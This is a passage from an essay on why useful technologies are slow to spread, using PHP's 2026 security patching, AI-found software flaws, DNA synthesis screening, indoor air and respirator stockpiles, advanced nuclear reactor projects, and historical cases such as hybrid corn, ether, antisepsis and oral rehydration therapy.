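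Economists call the patients' loss an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. The managers also have a personal reason to wait, because everyone will know who installed the update if it shuts down the hospital's computers, but nobody will notice if it prevents a theft.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found, its developers first noticed a serious flaw in how PHP handles running out of memory. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team came up with several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus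 and could not agree. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work to do. The work stopped and restarted over many months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls this "a structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

AI-assisted research ended the delay. On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August, Calif reported a working attack based on the same flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the flaw that day. Everyone at the foundation who worked on security made fixing it their top priority, and some eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The patches came out on 21 October, 71 days after the reports.

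Coordination took up some of those 71 days. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation explained in an interview (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*) why a PHP fix takes longer to reach users than a browser update. The project publishes source code, but most people get PHP from a Linux distributor or in a package that someone else has built. The team therefore gave distributors the patch in advance, on the condition that they keep it secret until the release. OpenAI and the security company Wiz contacted large hosting companies that the team didn't know, and firms such as Cloudflare prepared filters that could block attacks on websites not yet updated.

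The flaws did not stay completely secret until their release on 21 October. On 17 October, one of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to use them. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reports named after the flaws' nickname, quotes Amazon as saying it was unclear how the attacker had learned of them. On 20 October, the flaws' official identification numbers began circulating online. The next day, one distributor, Chainguard, published patched packages more than six hours early. Dusch objected that this exposed everyone else, because people can now work out an attack from a patch much faster.

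When the patches came out, some administrators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it was installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). By contrast, the hosting company DreamHost had updated its whole network by the next day, which protected its customers without their having to do anything.

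Measuring progress across the internet was harder. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* follows servers that reported an affected version of PHP and records when they first report a fixed one. Some distributors add a fix to an old version without changing its number, so the version number doesn't always show whether a server has been fixed. PHP 8.1 and older versions got no official fix, although the team helped distributors prepare their own. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that much of the internet was still vulnerable and that patching would probably continue for some time.

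The wave of break-ins that many expected did not come. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted attack attempts from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days, but the daily number of new addresses had leveled off by the weekend. Attackers did run their own code on a decoy server, and the security company Dream found signs of a campaign that had taken over 25 servers, some of them in a system connected with the US government.

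Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction. A good defence and a weak threat can look the same afterwards. This threat was probably weaker than people feared, because much of the internet stayed unpatched and still escaped. CrowdSec found that no public attack worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation. But the largest hosts had the patches early, and Whittaker credits the coordination as well as luck. An administrator who worked all night on 21 October cannot know whether it made any difference, and may find it harder to get the same effort from colleagues next time.

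In November, PHP's developers released patches for seven more critical flaws, including one that an October patch had not completely fixed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Everyone who had updated in October had to update again.

### Can people keep up with the flaws that AI finds?

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results for serious flaws in those projects up to 22 May:

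| Serious flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Flaws from that group that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Flaws that these checks confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Across all severities, they had patched 6% (97 of 1,596), based on figures in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Users still had to install these patches. The reported flaws include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked at maintainers' request.

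The numbers are low partly because most of these reports were recent, and software developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it acknowledges a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

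The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious, objecting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold them, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but this means outsiders have to take many of the numbers on trust.

Companies that owned their code moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of another Anthropic product, which finds flaws and suggests repairs, used it to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership. A company can change its own code as soon as its staff agree, whereas an open-source fix usually waits for volunteers. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't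 give the severity of the 2,100 flaws.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA by sending a sequence to a company that makes it for them. The company can screen the order by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and by checking that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Many companies already do this voluntarily, and the others could start without any new discovery.

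The US government first recommended screening in 2010. In April 2024, it issued a framework under which scientists with federal life-sciences funding were to buy only from companies that screened. The framework also covered benchtop synthesizers, which let laboratories make their own DNA. According to the Center for Health Security, manufacturers were supposed to build screening into these machines. Companies attested to their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, is a short statement in which the DNA company "self-attests" to following the rules.

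An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace the framework. In September 2026, the US health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, still said on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the new version was coming. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) calls the future of screening uncertain. Britain has published voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

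Even the 2024 gene synthesis screening framework left out buyers without federal funding. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, asks Congress to support extending the screening requirement to them. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter (GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

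Partial adoption does less good with DNA screening than with software patches. A hospital that installs a patch is safer even if others don't, but if nine in ten DNA companies screen their orders, someone with bad intentions can look for the tenth. Everyone's protection therefore depends largely on the least careful company, although screening by the rest still makes the search harder and catches careless customers.

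That company also has a commercial advantage. It saves the cost of checking orders and can offer faster delivery with fewer questions, while the public would bear the harm from a misused order. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule would remove this advantage, because companies that refused to screen would lose access to the American market. This is a good argument as applied to companies that want American customers, but the rule would not affect sales between two other countries.

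A science-only AI could make screening cheaper and more accurate, for example by predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does. Lower costs would make it easier for reluctant companies to agree to screen. But the companies would still lose some business by turning customers away, so governments would probably still need to require screening by law.

### Cleaner air and stored respirators

Buildings could protect people from airborne diseases, including new ones. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and filters remove particles that carry viruses. Far-ultraviolet lamps kill microbes in the air with light that hardly penetrates living skin or eyes. A standard model, the Wells–Riley equation, estimates a person's chance of infection in a shared room:

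P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt/Q).

Here I is the number of infectious people, q is the rate at which each releases infectious doses, p is how much air each person breathes per hour, t is the time they spend together and Q is the flow of clean air. Suppose that one pupil in a class of 30 is infectious and Iqpt/Q is 0.2. Each of the others has an 18% chance of infection, so about five of them will catch the disease. Doubling the flow of clean air reduces this to about three, and increasing it fivefold reduces it to about one. The model assumes that air mixes evenly, so it understates the risk to pupils sitting near the infectious one.

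Italian researchers compared more than 10,000 classrooms in the Marche region during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that the risk of infection was about 74% lower in rooms with mechanical ventilation, though schools with better ventilation may have differed in other ways. Only about 3% of the classrooms had mechanical ventilation.

The evidence for ultraviolet light is more mixed. In a room-sized test chamber, far-ultraviolet lamps removed about 98% of airborne bacteria. But when researchers in Australia put an older kind of germicidal lamp in the shared areas of care homes, they found no clear benefit on the trial's main measure and only a modest one in a further analysis. Residents could still infect each other in their bedrooms. Some of the reluctance to install such lamps is reasonable, because nobody has yet shown how much illness they prevent in ordinary buildings.

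The case for ventilation and filters is stronger, but landlords and schools have little incentive to install them. A portable filter costs a few hundred dollars, and rebuilding a ventilation system costs far more. The landlord or school pays upfront, while the benefits go to pupils, their families and the people those families would have infected. These benefits are also hard to notice, because parents can't tell which colds their children avoided.

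Governments have similar trouble with respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air. The US government sent out about 85 million from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile had roughly 12 million, when officials thought the country might need 3.5 billion in a year of severe pandemic. California had built up its own emergency stockpile, with about 50 million respirators. In 2011, the state was short of money and stopped maintaining it, which saved less than $6 million a year and seemed harmless at the time.

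### Is skilled labour the real limit?

Organisations may want to fix their systems but lack enough skilled people. Verizon's figures give this explanation some support. The median organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than the year before, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. An organisation that fixed 38% of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have fixed 38 and then 39, almost the same number despite the extra work. This calculation is rough, but Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, similarly concludes from over a billion repair records that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

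The volunteers and contractors who handle PHP's security reports are short of time and money, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). Between July and October 2026, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch, so AI has added to the team's work as well as reducing it.

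If labour is the limit, AI that writes and tests patches could remove it. This work, like writing proofs, might suit a science-only AI. Such an AI might even have helped with PHP's long disagreement. The team feared that some fixes would break other people's add-ons, and an AI could have tested each fix on thousands of add-ons and rewritten the add-ons that broke. The team would still have had to choose between the remaining drawbacks, but with much less guesswork.

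Automated repair would help less with installation. Log4Shell had a patch from the start, and the owners of those 227,000 obsolete Microsoft servers have had years to replace them. An AI could find forgotten copies of Log4j and test an update before a hospital installs it, which would lower the risk of a breakdown. The hospital would still have to give the AI access to its systems. If it did, and the risk fell from 1% to 0.1%, the expected cost of updating would fall from $3,000 to $300, and the managers would install the patch out of self-interest.

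Weak incentives can also cause a shortage of labour. Large companies earn a great deal from software built on PHP, but few pay for its upkeep, because they get the patches either way. Whittaker reports that the number of contributors has stayed about the same while bug reports have risen. Automated repair would make the shortage matter less, since the same work would need fewer people.

The labour explanation fits biosecurity much less well. DNA companies already have screening software. California had already bought its respirators, and more engineers would not have changed the decision to stop maintaining them.

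## What keeps advanced nuclear reactor designs from being built?

A power company that wants a new kind of reactor has to get a licence, raise billions of dollars and find fuel, and failing at any of these stops the project. *Getting More for Your Money* (Freed, Price and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the American think tank Third Way, reports that the United States built only about 3.3 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 25 years, roughly three large reactors' worth. Designs were available, since the survey found 22 active American projects with a specific reactor and site, but only seven of those projects had a committed buyer.

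### How the new designs differ

Almost all of today's power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. A large one produces about 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

The most conventional of the new designs are small light-water reactors, such as the 300-megawatt BWRX-300 from GE Vernova Hitachi. Its cooling water circulates without pumps because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. Builders hope to make much of each small reactor in factories, so the industry calls them small modular reactors, or SMRs.

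High-temperature gas-cooled reactors use helium instead of water as a coolant and can supply very hot steam to factories as well as electricity. X-energy's 80-megawatt Xe-100 runs on graphite balls containing thousands of coated uranium particles. The coating holds in radioactive material even at very high temperatures. X-energy therefore expects to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with 10 miles for an ordinary plant, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

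Some reactor designs, such as TerraPower's 345-megawatt Natrium, use liquid sodium as a coolant. Sodium carries heat well and doesn't need high pressure, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water.

Engineers built versions of all three designs decades ago. A 60-megawatt light-water reactor began supplying electricity in Pennsylvania in 1957, and a sodium-cooled one ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, started up in 1979 but closed after ten years because of repeated faults and expensive repairs, according to Canary Media's *X-energy gets federal environmental approval for Texas nuclear reactors*. These reactors showed that the physics worked, but left much more doubt about whether a company could run one reliably and at a profit.

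### Getting a licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors. Most developers of advanced designs now follow these steps:

1. The company discusses its design with the NRC before applying, sometimes for years.
2. It can ask the NRC to approve the site early. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, got this approval for Clinch River in 2019.
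3. It applies for a construction permit. NRC staff review the plant's safety and its effects on the environment, and the agency holds a hearing.
4. It builds the plant and applies for an operating licence, which requires another review.

A reactor's owner needs both a construction permit and an operating licence before it can load fuel. Companies can apply for a combined licence instead, but then they need a more complete design at the start.

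Fletcher (2026), in *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*, says that past reviews of new reactors could take five years. In 2015, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that developing a reactor design and getting it certified or licensed could cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including at most about $75 million in NRC fees. Most of the money went to engineering and tests, much of which a careful owner would want even if no regulator required it.

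The NRC can also reject an application. In 2022, it rejected one from the reactor company Oklo because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems.

### Why the first reactor costs so much

The last two reactors to start up in the United States, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, finished seven years late and more than $16 billion over the original estimate, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). They were the first American reactors of their type. On a first unit, suppliers have to learn to make unfamiliar parts and workers have to learn to install them, and engineers find mistakes in the drawings after construction has begun.

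Later units should be cheaper. If the cost falls by a fraction L each time the number of units doubles, the nth unit costs

C₁ × (1 − L)^(log₂ n),

where C₁ is the cost of the first. Ontario Power Generation planned to build four BWRX-300s at Darlington, near Toronto, for C$20.9 billion. It budgeted C$7.7 billion for the first, including about C$1.6 billion for systems that all four would share, so the first reactor alone would cost C$6.1 billion. With L at 20%, the next three would cost C$4.9 billion, C$4.3 billion and C$3.9 billion. Together that is C$13.1 billion, very close to the C$13.2 billion left in the budget. The plan therefore implied that costs would fall by about a fifth with each doubling. Makers of solar panels have done at least that well for decades, but in the United States and France the cost of reactors often rose as companies built more of them.

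In November 2026, Ontario Power Generation (OPG) said that Darlington's first unit would miss its target date of October 2030 and go over budget, and blamed unfinished engineering by GE Vernova Hitachi (World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026)). The supplier replied that inflation, purchasing and construction had also contributed. Keefer (2026), in *OPG Acknowledges the West’s First SMR is Behind Schedule*, explains that late engineering disrupts construction because a change to an earthquake calculation, for example, can alter the supports, the pipes and the position of equipment. Builders must then either continue and risk redoing the work, or wait for new drawings.

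Delay also adds interest. A company that spends $5 billion evenly over five years, at 8% interest, owes about $6.1 billion when the reactor starts. If the same spending takes ten years, the company owes about $7.5 billion.

Somebody has to pay for overruns, and Orrick's *Beyond Criticality* (2026) notes that in the past it was often the customers of regulated power companies. In South Carolina, two power companies abandoned a pair of half-built reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and their customers are still paying for the reactors. The developer of Sizewell C in England can charge customers during construction, which POWER Magazine says offsets financing costs. This makes borrowing cheaper partly because customers take on some of the risk.

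The first buyer also pays for lessons that help everyone else. Keefer reports that TVA wants to start building a BWRX-300 only when the design is more than 95% complete, and to learn from the mistakes made at Darlington. That is sensible for TVA, but if every power company waited for another to go first, nobody would build the reactor.

### Fuel that few plants make

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors split to release energy. Enrichment plants raise this to 3–5% for light-water reactors. Natrium and the Xe-100 need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains 5–20% uranium-235. The BWRX-300 avoids the need for HALEU by using a type of fuel that regulators have already licensed.

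Making HALEU doesn't require new physics. About three quarters of the work of enriching uranium to nearly 20% is done by the time it reaches 5%. But investors are reluctant to build a HALEU plant for reactors that don't exist yet, and power companies are reluctant to order reactors that may have no fuel.

Russia used to be the only commercial supplier of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). In December 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, TerraPower postponed its Natrium reactor by at least two years because it could no longer rely on Russian fuel. The American company Centrus began making HALEU in Ohio in 2023, at a plant meant to produce about 900 kilograms a year. The Department of Energy had estimated that American developers might need more than 40 tonnes by 2030, which that plant would take about 44 years to produce. The US government is releasing some HALEU from its own stocks and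 paying companies to build more capacity.

Ordinary nuclear fuel has bottlenecks too. Before enrichment, a chemical plant has to convert uranium into a compound that becomes a gas when heated. *America's Nuclear Revival Is Running Into a Fuel Supply Wall* (Zaremba, 2026) reports that only five plants in the world do this at scale. Western countries need about 44,000 tonnes a year and can convert about 34,000. Russia still has nearly half the world's enrichment capacity.

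The French company Orano wants to build an enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The NRC planned to finish its review by the end of April 2027 but moved the date to June after Orano asked for more time to answer questions, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC extends Project Ike review timetable* (2026). The fast schedule had assumed that Orano would provide a detailed comparison with Eagle Rock, a plant its predecessor had planned in Idaho. Orano didn't provide it, and the NRC's staff found fewer similarities than they had expected.

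Orano still expects to start enriching uranium in 2031, so two months may make little difference. Eagle Rock is more worrying, because the NRC licensed it in 2011 but the company never built it and gave up the licence in 2018.

### NuScale's project in Idaho

NuScale Power, an American company, got further with the NRC than any other developer of small reactors, but still failed to build its first plant. It said it had spent over $500 million preparing its application. The NRC approved its 50-megawatt light-water design in 2020 and certified it in January 2023.

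The customer was a group of mostly small, town-owned power companies in Utah and neighbouring states. They planned to build the plant at a federal laboratory site in Idaho, and the Department of Energy offered about $1.4 billion towards the cost. To make the project cheaper, they switched to fewer, larger modules, six of 77 megawatts each. But the NRC had not approved the larger version, so the new design needed another review.

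| | Earlier estimate | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the plant | $5.3 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Price per megawatt-hour | $58 | $89 |

The price rose by more than half even though new federal subsidies were expected to take about $30 off each megawatt-hour. Steel and other materials had become more expensive, and interest rates had risen by about two percentage points. Interest matters a great deal because most of the cost of nuclear power comes before the plant sells any electricity. Repaying $5 billion over 40 years costs about $253 million a year at 4% interest and $332 million at 6%.

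The towns had the right to leave at several points, and some had left. By 2023, the remaining members had signed up for only about a quarter of the plant's output, but the project needed about 80%. NuScale and the group cancelled it in November 2023. The NRC approved the 77-megawatt version in May 2025, a year and a half after the Idaho project was cancelled.

Better persuasion would probably not have saved the project. A small town takes a large risk when it promises to buy electricity for decades at an uncertain price, so officials had good reason to be nervous. A reactor that cost 40% less might have kept the towns in the project. That counts in favour of science-only AI, since making reactors cheaper is partly an engineering problem.

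### What changed in 2026

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced power reactors in 2026. By late November, none of the projects had an operating licence.

| Project | Reactors | Permit | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower) | One Natrium | March | Needs a new main contractor |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (TVA) | One BWRX-300 | September | No date for construction |
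| Long Mott, Texas (Dow and X-energy) | Four Xe-100s | 9 November | Dow hasn't decided whether to build |

Licensing has become faster. The Clinch River review took 14 months, four fewer than the NRC had scheduled (*NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026)). Long Mott's took 18 months, which Canary Media describes as about half the usual time for a construction permit. Even before the last two permits, Chris Levesque, TerraPower's chief executive, said the NRC was "no longer the big concern". He was more worried about finding workers and materials (Tamborrino and Camacho, *‘The opportunity is here’* (2026)).

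The projects have had less success with the next steps. TerraPower began construction in April, but its main contractor, Bechtel, left in September before taking on the full building contract (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). TerraPower says it can still start the plant in 2031. TVA is negotiating with its partners over costs, and its interim chief executive says local people should not have to pay for first-of-a-kind technology that benefits the whole world (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). Dow, a chemical company that wants both electricity and steam, may make a preliminary investment decision in 2027. *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young, 2026) finds that X-energy's permit has raised hopes, but costs remain high and some projects are struggling.

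Law, demand and money explain most of the change. In 2024, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to work more efficiently. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. The NRC has since agreed to make more use of data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tested. It has also proposed a broader, 553-page overhaul of licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Companies that run data centres want large amounts of steady power. The Department of Energy describes a $40 billion deal with Japan to build BWRX-300 reactors in Tennessee and Alabama.

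The designs are part of the reason reviews have become shorter. According to X-energy's *Solving for What's Next*, the Xe-100 was the first commercial reactor to qualify for a shorter environmental review, because the company could show that the plant would have little effect on its surroundings. But the NRC's schedule changed far more between 2024 and 2026 than any of the three designs did. Critics worry that hurried reviewers will miss risks, and nobody will know whether the critics are right until the reactors have run for some years.

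Small test reactors can also be built quickly. Three of them achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in June 2026 under a federal programme with a deadline of 4 July. Two months earlier, Freed and colleagues had dismissed this goal, comparing criticality to idling a car engine. None of the programme's projects had a commercial buyer at the time. Freed and colleagues wanted the government to take more risk on first commercial plants instead, since its energy lending had gone mainly to restarting old reactors and getting more power from existing ones.

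### Does China build faster?

China usually finishes a large reactor in about six years. In the Western Hemisphere, only six reactors began construction in the previous 40 years, according to nuclear-news' *The atomic clock is ticking* (2026), an excerpt from The Globe and Mail. The two that builders have completed, both at Vogtle, were late and expensive.

China was not much faster at building first units. Sanmen 1, the world's first reactor of the type used at Vogtle, took more than nine years, while Vogtle 3 took a little over ten. China's first commercial-scale pebble-bed reactor, a gas-cooled plant similar in concept to the Xe-100, took 11 years, from 2012 to 2023.

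China's advantage in building reactors comes mostly from its state-owned companies' ability to borrow cheaply and order many reactors, which keeps suppliers in business and lets experienced crews move from one site to the next. A country that builds two reactors and then stops loses most of what its workers learned.

### What a science-only AI could supply

Darlington is the best case for a science-only AI, because the owner mainly blames unfinished engineering. Turning a reactor concept into thousands of consistent drawings takes experienced engineers, and Keefer reports that GE Vernova Hitachi has been losing some to start-ups. An AI that could recalculate every support and pipe after a change, and correct all the drawings the same day, might prevent months of delay. The design was also much less finished than the construction permit suggested, so part of the apparent adoption gap here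 is unfinished design.

Such an AI could also run safety analyses, answer the NRC's technical questions and find cheaper ways to make coated fuel. It might have produced the comparison with Eagle Rock that Orano didn't supply. None of this requires much understanding of people, although regulators would have to decide how much to trust an AI's calculations.

A radically cheaper design would take longer to help than it might seem, because it would need new approvals, new suppliers and perhaps new fuel, and its first unit would again be a first of a kind. NuScale had a mild version of this problem when it enlarged its modules to save money. An AI that kept improving the design could even slow adoption if buyers waited for the next version. AI might do more good by improving how companies build one standard design.

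TVA already has a site, a permit and a design for Clinch River, but it hasn't settled who will pay if the first reactor goes over budget. An AI without human models could estimate the likely overrun more accurately, which might make the bargaining easier. TVA, its partners and the government would still have to agree on how to divide the extra cost.

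## Do much better technologies spread without persuasion?

A much cheaper reactor might have kept the towns in NuScale's Idaho project without anyone having to persuade them. A defender of science-only AI could argue that the same is true of other technologies. Most inventions are only a little better than what they replace, so somebody has to persuade people to adopt them. If an AI designed something overwhelmingly better, people might adopt it without persuasion, and the AI would not need to understand them.

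### Hybrid corn and ether

The classic evidence for this view comes from American farmers, who switched to hybrid corn (seed made by crossing inbred lines) in the 1930s and 1940s. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) fitted an S-shaped curve to each area's adoption records to estimate when adoption began, how fast it went and where it levelled off. In the fastest areas, around Iowa, hybrids went from 12% to 88% of corn acreage in about four years. Parts of the Southeast took at least twice as long.

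Profit explained most of the difference. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, so a farmer who had been getting 50 bushels an acre gained about 8 to 10, while one who had been getting 20 gained only 3 or 4. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where yields were low and unreliable, hybrid use levelled off at 30 to 60% of the acreage.

In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) added that people notice a large difference sooner than a small one. Farmers could also check for a difference at little expense, and almost none planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time. Southern farmers started late largely because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and good southern ones appeared only in the mid-1940s. A science-only AI might have shortened that part of the delay, since it came from unfinished research.

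The economic historian Richard Sutch doubts that hybrid corn seed spread without persuasion at first. Hybrids covered 0.7% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1933 and 99.5% in 1943, but Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, argues that they had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936. They yielded more in almost every field trial, but farmers could not save hybrid seed from their own crop and had to buy it again. Sutch attributes the early sales to a publicity campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it.

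Hybrids then did visibly better than ordinary corn in the drought of 1936. Sutch (2010), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn-Belt Drought*, adds that the resulting sales paid for research into better varieties. Both economists may be largely right. Profit can explain why Iowa adopted hybrids faster than Alabama once good seed was available, even if many of the first buyers came through a government campaign.

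Anaesthesia spread faster still. On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient having a jaw tumour removed at Massachusetts General Hospital. Gawande (2013) recounts in *Slow Ideas* that a surgeon published a report in November, and by mid-December doctors in Paris and London were using ether. By June, it had reached most regions of the world, although Morton had tried to keep its composition secret. Some older surgeons thought pain was a necessary evil, and some clergymen objected to relieving it in childbirth, but within seven years nearly every hospital in America and Britain used anaesthesia.

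The spread looks slower if we start counting earlier. The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, operated with ether in 1842 but did not publish his results until 1849. Ether took off only after a public demonstration at a well-known hospital, and it then spread within months.

### Phones, chatbots and solar panels

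Mobile phones are a more recent example. Sub-Saharan Africa had about two subscriptions for every 100 people in 2000 and about 45 in 2010. Fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala began using phones at sea in the late 1990s to find out which port had the highest fish prices. The economist Robert Jensen found that fishermen on more than 60% of the boats were using them by 2001, and that fishermen's profits had risen by about 8%. Nobody had to explain the benefit to them. Customers didn't need a licence to use a phone, although the companies that ran the networks needed licences from governments.

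ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch in November 2022. People could try it for free, within a minute, and see at once whether the answer was useful. But a count of users, like the early surveys of generative AI, does not show how much people have changed the way they work. Investors also, in effect, subsidized the free access.

Solar panels needed a much longer subsidy. For decades after the Bell Labs cell of 1954, the main buyers were people who had no cheap alternative, such as the builders of satellites and remote radio stations. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. From 2000, a German law made grid companies buy solar power at a fixed price for 20 years, initially about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, and pass the cost on to their customers.

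The subsidies mattered because somebody had to buy panels while they were expensive for the price to fall. The price has fallen by about a fifth with each doubling of the total number made, a decline like the one assumed in Darlington's budget for reactors. At that rate, a tenfold fall in price takes a little over ten doublings, which means making over a thousand times as many panels in total.

Since then, solar power has come much closer to spreading without persuasion. The world has been installing roughly 600 gigawatts of panels a year. Pakistan had no large national programme to promote solar, but it imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024 because households and factories wanted to escape an expensive and unreliable grid. A science-only AI could help most at the earlier stage, by designing a panel that was cheap from the start, so that governments would not need to spend decades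 supporting expensive ones.

### Why surgeons were slow to adopt antisepsis

In the mid-nineteenth century, infection killed as many as half of patients who had major operations. Joseph Lister, a British surgeon, began using carbolic acid to kill germs on hands, instruments and wounds, and published his results in 1867. Among his amputation patients, deaths fell from 16 out of 35 to 6 out of 40. Yet Gawande reports that two decades later, surgeons at Massachusetts General, where ether was first publicly demonstrated, still took little care in washing their hands.

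Gawande rejects money and difficulty as explanations. A surgeon whose patients survived would also attract more of them, and surgeons persevered with early ether inhalers even though they needed constant adjustment. He thinks two other differences mattered more. Pain was visible and ether stopped it immediately, whereas germs were invisible and infection set in after the operation. Ether also made the surgeon's own work easier, while carbolic acid burned his hands.

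A surgeon who tried Lister's method might not have noticed that it worked. If 15% of patients still died, as in Lister's later group, a surgeon who tried it on five patients had a 56% chance of losing at least one. Ether's effect, by contrast, was visible in the first patient to have it, who lay quietly while the surgeon cut.

Cognition and Culture's *The spread of medical innovations*, a reply to Gawande, points out that doctors may be right to hesitate. It cites a review of ten years of articles in a leading medical journal that found many accepted treatments did not work. In 1890, Lister himself gave up one part of his method, spraying carbolic acid over the operating table. But caution about details of the method hardly explains why surgeons kept operating in coats stiff with old blood. In Gawande's account, they changed after German surgeons began to see themselves as scientists and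 trained young doctors from abroad, who taught the new standards when they returned home.

### A cure made of sugar, salt and water

Oral rehydration therapy should have spread as quickly as ether did. Cholera and other diarrhoeal diseases kill by dehydration, and drinking plain water does little good because the gut can't absorb it. In the 1960s, scientists discovered that sugar helps the gut absorb fluid. In 1971, cholera broke out in a camp for Bangladeshi refugees, and the doctors ran out of intravenous fluid. They gave patients a solution of sugar, salt and water instead, and 3.6% died, compared with the usual 30%.

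A decade later, few families were using it. Gawande explains that a child with severe diarrhoea often vomits when made to drink, so the treatment can seem to make things worse. The parent has to continue until the diarrhoea stops, which can take five days. Too much salt is dangerous, and even nurses often got the steps wrong.

In 1980, the Bangladeshi charity BRAC began sending teams of young women door to door. They taught each mother seven short messages and had her make the solution herself. Few households had standard spoons, so BRAC's scientists worked out a recipe using a fistful of sugar and a three-finger pinch of salt. After finding that workers taught badly when they rushed, BRAC limited them to ten households a day and paid them according to how much the mothers remembered.

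The campaign reached 12 million families. Three decades later, almost 90% of Bangladeshi children with severe diarrhoea were getting the solution. Child deaths from diarrhoea fell by more than 80% between 1980 and 2005, though other improvements in health probably contributed. But Gawande cites research finding that countries that promoted the solution without personal visits failed almost entirely. A science-only AI could have discovered the solution and tested whether a three-finger pinch contained a safe amount of salt, but it would have been less likely to find out why mothers stopped giving the solution to their children.

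### Golden Rice

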